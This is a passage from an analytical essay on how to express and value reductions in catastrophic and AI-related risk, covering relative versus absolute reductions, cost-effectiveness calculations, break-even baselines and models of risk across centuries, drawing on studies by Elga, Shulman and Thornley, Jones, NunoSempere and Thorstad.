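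Elga and colleagues gave each of three groups a different version of the problems. The first version stated how much the money would lower the probability of each disaster, and the second stated how much it would raise the probability of avoiding each disaster. The third also gave the factor by which the money would multiply that probability, such as 2.25. Average allocations were similar across the versions, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.90, and people fell well short of the best allocation in all three. Elga and colleagues concluded that the framing made little difference.

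Some of the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. One statistical test compared the average share given to a project in each version and found no difference, but it could not have found one. The three shares in a problem always add up to 100%, so the average share is one-third in every version, however people divide the money.

Other results suggest framing had some effect. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to people's choices, with one weight for the baseline chance of survival and another for how much the money would help. The weight on the baseline was 0.97 when the problems described falling risks, but 0.34 and 0.40 in the two versions that described rising chances of survival. Fitting the same formula to the best allocations gave a weight of 3.63. So people paid too little attention to baselines in every version, and perhaps even less when they read about survival.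 The correlation between their choices and the best allocation also fell, from 0.74 to 0.52.

The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, although it should have made the problems easier. About 59% of participants who saw it failed a check on whether they understood the task, compared with 34% or 35% in the other versions. Elga and colleagues analysed only those who passed, so their comparison excluded the people most confused by the multiplier. The multiplier applied to survival, and people might find a multiplier on risk easier, since "half the risk" is a familiar phrase. Still, the failures suggest that anyone who asks the public for multipliers should check that people understand them.

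Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete spending plans, each with its effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. A government could compare packages of AI policies in the same way. Forecasters would have to estimate how the policies in each package overlap, and the experts in the nuclear study seem to have judged overlap differently from the superforecasters.

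### A test with the same respondents

None of the four forecasting studies of policy effects described in the last section reported how the same people answered in two formats, so they can't show how often someone's stated relative reduction differs from the one implied by their probabilities. A crossover experiment, in which each participant answers in both formats at different times, could measure this for AI policies.

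Participants would judge how each of about six specific policies, such as licensing for the largest AI systems, would affect the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Researchers would instruct them to count only what each policy causes. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups and leave at least two weeks between sessions so that participants are less likely to remember their answers.

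| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilities without and with each policy | Share of the risk removed |
| 2 | Share of the risk removed | Probabilities without and with each policy |
| 3 | Probabilities without and with each policy | The same questions again |
| 4 | Share of the risk removed | The same questions again |

Groups 3 and 4 are needed because people change their answers even when the question stays the same. If participants who switch formats are as consistent as those who repeat one, or more so, then switching formats does not explain the inconsistency. Comparing Groups 1 and 2 shows whether the order matters, since someone who has recently written down a baseline may think more carefully about what a share of it means. Answers from the first session can also be compared across formats without any influence from earlier answers.

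For each policy, researchers would calculate the relative reduction from the participant's two probabilities and compare it with the share the participant stated. They could reasonably count the two figures as consistent if neither is more than 1.5 times the other. If a participant gives probabilities of 2% and 1.5%, the calculated reduction is 25%, so any stated share from 17% to 37.5% would pass. An error in the relative reduction causes the same proportional error in the absolute reduction, so this rule also limits how much the format could change the estimated benefit. A tolerance much wider than 1.5 would be of little use because the groups' relative reductions for single policies in the nuclear study differed by factors of only 1.7 to 3.3.

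Zero and negative effects need a separate rule, since ratios don't work for them. A participant who says in one format that a policy does nothing and in the other that it removes 5% of the risk may only have rounded, but one who says in one format that it lowers the risk and in the other that it raises it has contradicted themselves. The survey should accept small decimals and show each percentage as "1 in X" beside the answer, so that sceptics can report a small effect without rounding it to zero. It should not show other people's estimates or a list of example probabilities unless the researchers randomly assign those too.

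The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose the ratio between a participant's stated and computed reductions typically varies by a factor of two, and the researchers want to detect a tendency for one format to give answers 20% larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 115 people in groups 1 and 2 combined, if each answered about one policy. That is close to the number of experts in the nuclear study. Comparing experts with superforecasters, or people with high and low baselines, would require more people.

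Consistent answers can still be wrong, and nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to be useful. To find out which format produces more accurate answers, the researchers could add questions about measures with known effects, such as vaccines or seat belts. Karger similarly proposes using questions about deaths from lightning to test ways of asking about rare events. For the AI questions, researchers could reward participants for predicting what a group of accurate forecasters would say. In the interview, Karger describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in which that reward worked about as well on short-term questions as paying people for accuracy, and both worked better than no reward.

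A test with a separate group could then measure how readers value the results. Each person would see the same policy effects, some as a share of the risk removed and others as percentage points, always with the baseline, and state the most a government should spend on each policy. If people offered more for "a quarter of a 20% risk" than for "5 percentage points of a 20% risk", the wording alone would have changed their judgement. Repeating the test at a baseline of 0.12% would show whether they notice that a quarter of the risk is then only 0.03 percentage points.

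## What a cost-effectiveness calculation needs

A government deciding whether to pay for a policy has to compare the cost with the *expected benefit*, which is the average benefit across all the ways the future might go. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, counted in lives or in money. The expected loss is B × L without the policy and (B − A) × L with it, where B is the baseline probability and A is the absolute reduction. Subtracting the second from the first gives

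expected benefit = A × L.

A cost-effectiveness calculation uses the relative reduction r only to find the absolute reduction, A = B × r, where B is the baseline risk. If an adviser tells a minister only that a policy removes a quarter of the risk, the minister still needs the baseline to work out the absolute reduction.

A donor who pays for a campaign buys only a better chance that governments will adopt the policy. If the campaign raises the probability of adoption from q₀ to q₁, the probability of catastrophe falls from B − q₀A to B − q₁A, so

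expected benefit of the campaign = (q₁ − q₀) × A × L.

Governments that adopt the policy may also have to spend an amount K to run it. A campaign that costs F is then worthwhile if (q₁ − q₀) × (A × L − K) is greater than F. If K is greater than A × L, a successful campaign does harm even if F is small.

### A $500 million campaign

Williams and colleagues asked participants in the nuclear study how likely governments were to adopt each policy, both under current conditions and if a nonprofit team received $500 million to campaign for it. The table applies the formula to the crisis communications network, assuming 10 million deaths per catastrophe, the study's threshold. The first three rows are the groups' median answers, and the rest are calculated from them.

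| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction if the network exists | 0.85 pp | 0.1 pp |
| Probability of adoption without the money | 15% | 10% |
| Probability of adoption with the money | 25% | 18% |
| Rise in the probability of adoption | 10 pp | 8 pp |
| Reduction due to the money | 0.085 pp | 0.008 pp |
| Expected lives saved | 8,500 | 800 |
| Cost per expected life | about $59,000 | $625,000 |

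On the experts' figures, the money has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of saving 10 million people, and otherwise it saves nobody. The cost per life is 10.6 times as high on the superforecasters' figures, because the groups differ by a factor of 8.5 on how many percentage points of risk the network would remove and by a factor of 1.25 on how much adoption would rise. A donor who saw only the groups' median relative reductions, 25% and 15%, would think they disagreed by a factor of 1.7.

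These costs are only illustrative, because the product of medians is not generally the median of the products. Other medians from the same survey give different costs. Williams and colleagues also report the factor by which each respondent thought the money would multiply the probability of adoption. The median factor was 1.4 for experts, which would raise the probability from 15% to only 21%, and 1.3 for superforecasters, which would raise it from 10% to 13%. The cost per life would then be about $98,000 for experts and $1.7 million for superforecasters. If we instead keep the adoption figures in the table and multiply each group's median forecast by its median relative reduction, the costs are about $40,000 and $417,000.

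The calculation also slightly understates the network's effect, because the unconditional forecasts already include some chance that the network is adopted. If an expert puts that chance at 15%, correcting for it raises the estimated effect from 0.85 to 1 percentage point.

The formula could also be biased in the other direction, because it assumes that the network works equally well whether or not governments needed a campaign to persuade them to join. Some participants doubted the network's value because states have left existing hotlines unused, and a reluctant government might do the same with this one.

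The number of deaths may matter more than any of these corrections. If the average nuclear catastrophe killed 100 million people instead of 10 million, the cost per life saved would fall to $5,900 on the experts' figures and $62,500 on the other group's. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) uses about $5,000 as the lowest price at which a donor can save a life by other means. Both groups' costs are above that price with 10 million deaths, but the experts' cost comes close to it with 100 million. Williams and colleagues' warning against using their results for cost-effectiveness estimates therefore deserves attention.

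### The break-even baseline

People who disagree about the baseline can still agree about what to do. If a policy costs C, setting the expected benefit equal to the cost gives the *break-even baseline*:

break-even baseline = C / (r × L).

Suppose the loss from an AI catastrophe is $8,000 trillion, which is $1 million for each of eight billion people, and that a policy removes 10% of the risk. If the policy costs $100 billion, it breaks even at a baseline probability of catastrophe of 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. If it costs $10 trillion, it breaks even at 1.25%. The policy is worthwhile for anyone whose baseline is higher than the break-even probability.

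The worried expert at 20% and the sceptic at 0.12% should therefore both support the $100 billion policy. She expects a benefit of $160 trillion and he expects $0.96 trillion, which is still nearly ten times the cost. They should disagree about the $10 trillion policy, which is worth 16 times its cost by her estimate and about a tenth of its cost by his. His whole expected loss from AI is only $9.6 trillion, so he should reject any policy that costs $10 trillion, even one that ended the risk.

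The 2022 tournament's median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Here too, both medians are above the lower threshold, but only the AI experts' median is above the higher one.

A break-even baseline partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to guide policy. A government that refuses to choose between 0.38% and 3% can still ask the easier question of whether the risk is above 1 in 8,000 (0.0125%). But this still requires a judgment about the same probability, and someone who thinks such probabilities have no basis will not accept a confident answer. The threshold also depends on r and L. If the cheaper policy removes 3% of the risk instead of 10%, its break-even baseline rises from 0.0125% to 0.042%.

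A policy's side effects can matter far more than its budget. The policy in an earlier example prevents a quarter of catastrophes but causes one in 0.05% of the worlds that would otherwise be safe. If a catastrophe causes a loss of $8,000 trillion, that side effect has an expected cost of about $4 trillion, which is 40 times the policy's $100 billion price.

### When the relative reduction is enough

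Relative reductions are enough to rank policies that cost the same, act on the same risk and share one baseline. The expected benefit of each policy is then r multiplied by the same B × L, so the policy with the largest r ranks first whatever B is. If the worried expert and the sceptic agree that inspections would remove 20% of the risk and an equally expensive reporting rule 10%, they can both prefer inspections without discussing how likely catastrophe is. An official with a fixed budget for AI safety will often face a choice like this.

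A donor to a campaign must also consider how much the money would change the chance that the policy is adopted. The next table covers the general policies in the nuclear study, using the experts' medians. The figures for expected lives assume $500 million spent on each policy alone and, as before, 10 million deaths per catastrophe. The experts also ranked nine policies by how much they wanted the $500 million to go to each. The last column gives each policy's average rank, with lower numbers meaning a stronger preference.

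| Policy | Relative reduction | Rise in adoption | Expected lives (calculated) | Average rank for funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 10 pp | 8,500 | 2.9 |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 15 pp | 7,500 | 3.5 |
| Rules on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 10 pp | 5,000 | 3.6 |
| End of president's sole authority | 10% | 10 pp | 1,000 | 6.3 |
| Test ban | 10% | 3.5 pp | 175 | 4.7 |
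| End of production for bombs | 9% | 1.5 pp | 15 | 5.7 |

The test ban and the end of the president's sole authority have the same median relative reduction, but the experts thought funding would raise the chance of adoption nearly three times as much for the second. The rest of the gap in expected lives comes from the median absolute reductions, which are 0.05 pp for the test ban and 0.1 pp for ending sole authority. These can differ even though the median relative reductions are the same, because each median is taken separately across the experts' answers.

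The experts' own ranking matches the calculated one for the top three policies, but they put ending the president's sole authority last, perhaps because some of them thought it would raise the risk. They ranked the rules on AI higher when considering where the money should go (an average rank of 3.6) than when considering which policies they would most like governments to adopt (4.6, behind the test ban at 4.3).

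Relative reductions can mislead when policies address different risks. Toby Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI. On those figures, a treaty that halved the nuclear risk would remove 0.05 pp, while a policy that removed a twentieth of the AI risk would remove 0.5 pp, ten times as much. But Ord puts the probability of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, much higher than the existential risk from one, because humanity would probably recover. If the treaty also halved the probability of war, it would reduce it by 2.5 pp. To compare the two policies, a government would then have to decide how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a war from which humanity recovers.

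A relative reduction alone is also not enough to decide whether to act at all. The public's two median answers about the probability of extinction from AI are 2% and 1 in 30 million. With a loss of $8,000 trillion, removing a tenth of the risk is worth $16 trillion at the first baseline and about $27 million at the second. A $100 billion policy that did this would be worth far more than it cost at the first baseline and far less at the second.

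If policies have large and different costs, two people who agree on every relative reduction may rank them in opposite orders. Suppose a modest policy removes 10% of the risk for $100 billion and an ambitious one removes 30% for $5 trillion. For the sceptic, the net benefit is about $0.9 trillion from the modest policy and −$2.1 trillion from the ambitious one. For the worried expert, it is about $160 trillion and $475 trillion. The ambitious policy is better if removing another 20% of the risk is worth the extra $4.9 trillion, which it is for anyone whose baseline is above 0.31%.

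### Benefits calculated from percentage points

Published analyses of spending on catastrophic risks have expressed its effect in different ways. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley express it as an absolute reduction in probability. They apply the US government's usual cost-benefit method to a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade, defined as one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

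Each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, since the world has fewer than nine billion people. A reduction of 0.1 pp lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 pp, or 181,500 expected lives saved in a population of 330 million. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then *discount* this amount at 7% a year for ten years, because later benefits count for less, which leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

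They deliberately chose cautious numbers. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on caring about future generations.

Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 pp reduction by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in all the ways our own might turn out. They call this a low bar, since the measures need to prevent a catastrophe in only 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. But someone who puts the baseline risk for the decade at 0.1% would have to believe that the measures remove all of it.

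The effect is easier to judge as a relative reduction. Using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the combined risk from the three sources at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. A reduction of 0.1 pp is then 5.4% of the risk per decade, and 0.5 pp is 27%.

The 5.4% seems modest, but the 27% is harder to accept. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion would go on biological threats and at most $10 billion each on nuclear weapons and AI. Ord's estimate of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics over a century works out at 0.3% per decade, so even eliminating that risk would provide only 0.3 pp of the 0.5 pp reduction. The other 0.2 pp would have to come from the much smaller sums spent on nuclear weapons and AI, unless the pandemic risk is higher than 0.3%. Shulman and Thornley think it is higher, because Ord's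 3% excludes pandemics from which humanity would recover.

The case for spending on AI doesn't require such a large effect. On their most cautious assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it removes 0.0015 pp. Ord's 10% over a century is about 1.05% per decade, so the money would need to remove only 0.15% of the AI risk. If the sceptic's 0.12% by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, his risk for the decade would be about 0.016%, and the same money would have to remove about a tenth of it. (This comparison is rough, because his figure is for existential catastrophe and theirs is for five billion deaths.)

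Shulman and Thornley can use history to estimate a baseline for pandemics like COVID-19, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe. The world has had about one pandemic that bad per century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual risk by 0.2 pp would be worth $32 billion a year. They then restate 0.2 pp as 20% of the baseline and say that this "seems easily achievable". The relative figure helps readers judge whether the measures could work, although their value depends on the absolute reduction.

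The loss also depends on whose lives a government counts. Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions imply an American loss of about $646 trillion, about a twelfth of the $8,000 trillion used above for the whole world. At that figure, the $10 trillion policy that removes 10% of the risk would break even at a baseline risk of 15.5% instead of 1.25%. They note that a measure costing $1 trillion for each 0.1 pp of risk removed would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

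Counting future generations would push the threshold the other way. If preventing extinction were worth 1,000 times as much, the $10 trillion policy would break even at 0.00125%, and even the sceptic should support it. Shulman and Thornley think that a government which followed this reasoning would impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept it. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for governments partly for that reason. (The benefit to future generations also depends on the other dangers that humanity would have to survive.)

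The timing of the benefit can matter as much as its size. If a policy's entire benefit arrived in 2100, 74 years from now, a discount rate of 3% would divide its value by 9, and a rate of 7% would divide it by 149. The $100 billion policy would then break even at 0.11% or 1.9%, instead of 0.0125%. The sceptic would only just support it at the 3% discount rate and reject it at the 7% rate.

### How much to spend if money removes a fixed share of the risk

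Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a proportional effect and asks how much of its income a society should give up. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. If each person spends x on safety, the probability of extinction is

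δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the baseline, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, N is the number of people, and α measures how quickly spending works. The relative reduction is therefore φ(1 − e^(−αNx)). This does not depend on δ₀, so Jones assumes that a given amount of spending produces the same risk ratio at every baseline.

In his central case, spending could remove at most half of the risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years would then cut a 1% risk to 0.75%. The exponential has diminishing returns, so spending the same amount again would cut the risk only to about 0.63%.

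People in the model should increase spending on safety until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times annual consumption per person. In the central case, he gives no weight to future generations. The table shows his results for different baselines. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

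| Baseline risk | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Remaining risk | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0 pp | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0.11 pp | 22% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0.33 pp | 33% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 0.80 pp | 40% |

A given sum removes the same share of the risk at every baseline, but the relative reduction in the table rises with the baseline because people in more danger choose to spend more. Someone comparing the reductions in worried and unworried societies could easily mistake the effect of a larger budget for evidence that safety measures work better where the risk is higher.

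The best amount to spend depends on φ × δ₀, the number of percentage points of risk that spending could remove, so a person with a higher baseline estimate of the risk shouldn't always want to spend more. If the baseline doubles from 1% to 2% and half of the risk is still removable, spending should rise from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%. But if spending can't remove any of the added risk, φ falls from a half to a quarter, φ × δ₀ stays at 0.5 percentage points, and spending should stay at 15.8%.

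Jones's model also has a break-even baseline, below which a society should spend nothing. This is approximately the baseline at which ξ × T × W equals 1, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available for spending, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk endangers, in years of GDP. In the central case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the break-even baseline is about a third of 1%. Solving the model without the approximation gives about 0.24%.

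If the sceptic's 0.12% and the worried expert's 20% both applied to the coming decade, optimal spending in the central case would be zero for the sceptic and about 46% of GDP for the expert. A 20% risk is well above the range Jones considered, and it is doubtful that any economy could usefully spend that much on AI safety. Jones also considers a modest form of altruism that in effect triples the value of the lives at stake. With that change, the sceptic's optimal spending rises from zero to about 4.7% of GDP.

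Jones presents a simpler calculation for readers who distrust the full model. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, multiplied by the risk and by the value of a life in years of consumption. With cautious numbers, this is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. To support the 0.01, he suggests that if everyone spent 1% more on safety, the probability of extinction would plausibly fall by at least 0.01%. He means 0.01% of the risk, which is 0.0001 percentage points at a baseline of 1%. Misreading it as 0.01 percentage points would make safety spending seem 100 times as effective.

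To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including baselines from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he allowed baselines of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share with no spending fell to 13%. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's later view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that the right amount is far above current spending.

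The 8.1% is the average of the best budgets from ten million simulations, each of which assumes that society knows the true values of the inputs. A real government has to choose one budget before it knows them, and the best budget under uncertainty may not equal that average. The central case, whose inputs are close to the simulated averages, gives a budget almost twice as large.

The estimates of how well spending works are even weaker. Nobody has measured what share of the risk a year's GDP would remove, and if either that share or φ were a fifth of its central value, the best level of spending would be zero. Jones compares his results with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he adds that there is little sense that this was the right amount. The comparison makes large spending to reduce a small risk seem less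 strange, but it is not evidence that spending can make AI safer.

### The price of a basis point

Some philanthropists who fund work on existential risk judge a project by its cost per *basis point* (0.01 pp) of risk removed. A proposal called *01% Fund* would strongly favour projects that each remove more than one basis point. To remove one basis point, a project would have to eliminate 0.05% of the AI risk estimated by the worried expert, but 8.3% of the risk estimated by the sceptic.

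NunoSempere collected earlier estimates of how much a basis point is worth in a post he wrote a few years before publishing it. One person suggested between $100 million and $1 billion, based on the projects then seeking money. Another arrived at $3.5 billion, which matches the cost of saving 700,000 lives (0.01% of seven billion) at $5,000 each. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy estimated $200 trillion per "world saved", or $20 billion per basis point. NunoSempere's own earlier estimate was at least $70 billion.

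He thinks many of these answers confuse what a thing is worth with what a buyer should pay for it. He values good headphones at $6,000 or more but would not pay that, because he can buy an excellent pair for less than $500. Similarly, a donor with limited money should look for the cheapest basis points and reject expensive ones, even those whose benefits exceed their costs.

To set a maximum price, NunoSempere imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. The project would cost about $3 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. He suspects that anything more expensive is grossly inefficient.

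The two experts can reach different conclusions under this test, although they agreed when they compared costs and benefits. The $100 billion policy that removes 10% of the risk costs $500 million per basis point on the worried expert's baseline and $83 billion per basis point on the sceptic's. Both experts supported it because these figures are well below the $800 billion per basis point implied by a loss of $8,000 trillion. But at a maximum price of $3 billion per basis point, the baseline risk at which the policy breaks even rises from 0.0125% to 3.3%, and only the worried expert would still support it.

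NunoSempere derives his minimum price differently, from the premise that donors who care about existential risk would happily spend all their money to end it. They should therefore eagerly accept any project that removes risk at or below the average price this implies, which he estimates at about $5.4 million per basis point.

The baseline cancels out under this rule. If the donors have M to spend on a risk of B, they pay M/B per unit of risk removed, so a project that removes A is worth A × M/B, or r × M. With $10 billion, the worried expert would pay $5 million per basis point and the sceptic $833 million, but each would pay $1 billion for a project that removes a tenth of the risk. So a relative reduction is enough for donors who have already committed a fixed sum to one risk and have no other use for it. NunoSempere points out that the rule stops working if the donors have more money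 than they need to end the risk.

Estimates of the actual cost of reducing existential risk are very uncertain. NunoSempere assumes that the whole AI safety community has reduced the risk by between 0.01 and 2 pp, then divides the cost of its members' work by that reduction. This gives a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point. The sceptic would have to reject most of the assumed range, because a reduction of 2 pp is about 17 times his entire baseline.

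Mistakes with units can cause errors almost as large. NunoSempere describes an illustrative project from the research group Rethink Priorities that would reduce existential risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion, which he converts to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so each would cost $133 million to $333 million. If the 0.6% is a relative reduction, each basis point would cost more.

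Donors also need to check which catastrophe a basis point refers to. On the experts' figures, the campaign for the crisis network removes 8.5 basis points of risk for $500 million, or about $59 million per basis point, far below NunoSempere's maximum price. But the campaign reduces the risk of a war that kills 10 million people, while his price is for reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive would save 800 times as many lives.

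## How other and later risks change the value of a reduction

The benefit formula multiplies the absolute reduction by a fixed loss, L, but the loss from human extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise have survived. If a policy prevents AI from killing everyone in 2060 but an engineered pandemic does so in 2070, the policy has saved only ten years of human history. The value of removing one percentage point of AI risk therefore depends on the other risks humanity faces, both in the same period and afterwards.

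### Two risks in the same period

Suppose humanity faces an AI risk p and another, independent risk q over the same period, and that either catastrophe would be the end. Humanity survives only if it escapes both, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q). If a policy lowers the AI risk by d, the probability becomes (1 − p + d)(1 − q), so

rise in overall survival = d × (1 − q).

The factor 1 − q appears because the other catastrophe still happens in a share q of the worlds where the policy prevents an AI catastrophe.

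If two independent risks are 10% and 90%, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total to 90%, a fall of 1 percentage point. Removing the 90% risk lowers it to 10%, a fall of 81 percentage points. The second fall is 81 times the first because the larger risk is nine times the smaller, and a world saved from the larger risk is also nine times as likely to survive the risk that remains (90% rather than 10%).

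Whatever q is, the policy multiplies overall survival by (1 − p + d)/(1 − p). It therefore raises the chance of overall survival by the same proportion as the chance of surviving AI, but not by the same number of percentage points or the same amount in log odds. Elga and colleagues derive from this the rule that money should go first to the risk with the lowest s/a, where s is the chance of surviving the risk and a is how much the whole budget would add to that chance. Suppose the whole budget could raise the chance of surviving one risk from 20% to 40%, or another from 40% to 70%. The ratios are 1 and 1.33, so the first risk has priority. The best plan spends two-thirds of the budget on the first risk and the rest on the second, for an overall survival chance of 16.7%. Spending everything on the first gives 16%, and spending everything on the second gives 14%.

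These effects are small when survival is likely. In an online discussion of the study, Elga calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement does 10% more good if applied to the first. If the 90% were 80%, it would do about 24% more good. He agreed with a commenter that the effect hardly matters when every risk is close to zero, and added that Toby Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk.

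Ord puts total existential risk by 2100 at one in six and the risk from AI at 10%. If the AI risk is independent of the other risks, the others come to 7.4%, and a policy that removes 1 pp of AI risk raises the overall chance of survival by 0.93 pp. An analyst who ignored the other risks would overstate the policy's effect by only 8%. But someone who puts AI risk at 90% should expect a 1 pp cut in pandemic risk to raise the overall chance of survival by just 0.1 pp.

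The risks are probably not independent, since incompetent governments would make several catastrophes more likely. Suppose the other risk is 10% on average but 30% in cases where an AI policy would prevent an AI catastrophe. Each percentage point of AI risk removed then adds 0.7 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, rather than the 0.9 it would add if the risks were independent. A policy could also lower both risks, as DNA screening might. The formula would then understate its benefit because it counts only the reduction in AI risk.

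### One century after another

If a policy prevents an AI catastrophe this century, another catastrophe may still occur in the next. Thorstad (2023), a philosopher, argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high should for this reason place less value on reducing it, contrary to what most would expect. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The policy affects only the present century's risk.

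Let V be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives the century, gains v, and begins the next one in exactly the same position. So

V = (1 − r) × (v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.

Surviving the present century is worth that century plus everything after it, or v + V, which simplifies to v/r. A policy that lowers this century's risk by d adds d to the probability of getting this prize, so

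value of an absolute reduction d = d × v/r.

A policy that removes a fraction f of the risk lowers it by d = f × r. Substituting this into the formula gives f × r × v/r, and the two r's cancel:

value of a relative reduction f = f × v.

The table works both results through at two levels of risk.

| | r = 1% per century | r = 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 99v | 4v |
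| Value of surviving this century | 100v | 5v |
| Removing a tenth of this century's risk | 0.1 pp × 100v = 0.1v | 2 pp × 5v = 0.1v |
| Removing 1 pp of this century's risk | 1 pp × 100v = 1v | 1 pp × 5v = 0.05v |
| Removing all of this century's risk | 1v | 1v |

A one-percentage-point reduction is worth 20 times as much when the baseline risk is 1% per century as when it is 20%, because humanity can expect a much longer future if it survives. Its chance of lasting ten centuries is 90% at the lower baseline and 11% at the higher one. A given relative reduction has the same value at both baselines, since it removes 20 times as many percentage points at the higher one, where each is worth a twentieth as much.

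The two experts agree that the licensing scheme removes a quarter of the risk, but the worried expert puts that risk at 20% and the sceptic puts it at 0.12%. If these are constant risks per century and AI is the only danger, the scheme is worth 0.25v to both of them. The worried expert multiplies 5 pp by 5v, and the sceptic multiplies 0.03 pp by 833v. Their 167-fold disagreement about percentage points has no effect on the value of the scheme.

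However, the cancellation works only when the reduction is a fraction of total existential risk. Suppose both experts add an independent 5% risk per century from other causes. The total is then 24% for her and 5.1% for him. The scheme removes about 20% of her total but only 0.56% of his, so it is worth 0.2v to her and 0.0056v to him, a ratio of 36. The sceptic's low AI risk no longer implies a long future, because something else will probably cut it short.

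Thorstad argues against the claim that the best ways to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. In the simple model, even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. An action that cut the risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of a century, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty. Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that correcting three common errors puts the value of reducing existential risk substantially below leading estimates.

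He also considers the objection that halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so comparing reductions in percentage points would be fairer. He replies that switching to percentage points makes the result worse for the pessimist, as the formula shows. But neither formula includes costs. If a given budget removes the same fraction of the risk at every baseline, as Jones assumes, it produces the same value at each. If it removes the same number of percentage points, it produces 20 times as much value at a baseline of 1% as at 20%. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the policy and can't be determined from the model.

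### Lasting policies and growing centuries

A policy might outlast the century. If it removes a fraction f of the risk in every future century, its value rises from f × v to

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

A permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56v at a risk of 20% and 11v at a risk of 1%. The value of a relative reduction now depends on the baseline, and is again lower when the estimated risk is higher. Even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v at a risk of 20%. Thorstad thinks it implausible that institutions founded today, or their successors, will still be reducing risk in the very distant future. That is a fair objection to crediting a licensing agency with permanent effects. It applies less to knowledge, because a reliable method of controlling AI systems might still work after the agency that funded it had closed.

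Future centuries might also be worth more than this one, if more people are alive or their lives are better. If the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as the present one, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v/r. If it is worth N² times as much, the value is f × v(2 − r)/r². A 10% cut at a risk of 20% is then worth 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth. At a risk of 2%, the values are 5v and 495v. Faster growth puts more of the future's value in later centuries, which a civilisation at high risk is unlikely to reach, so a high baseline risk reduces the policy's value by a larger factor.

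Thorstad's conclusion fails if value grows exponentially, fast enough to outpace the risk, because the expected value of the future is then infinite. At a risk of 20% per century, this takes growth of only 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year. He replies that no economist expects exponential growth to continue indefinitely. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. His reply seems right, but it means his finite totals depend on growth eventually slowing as well as on the risk staying high.

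### The time of perils

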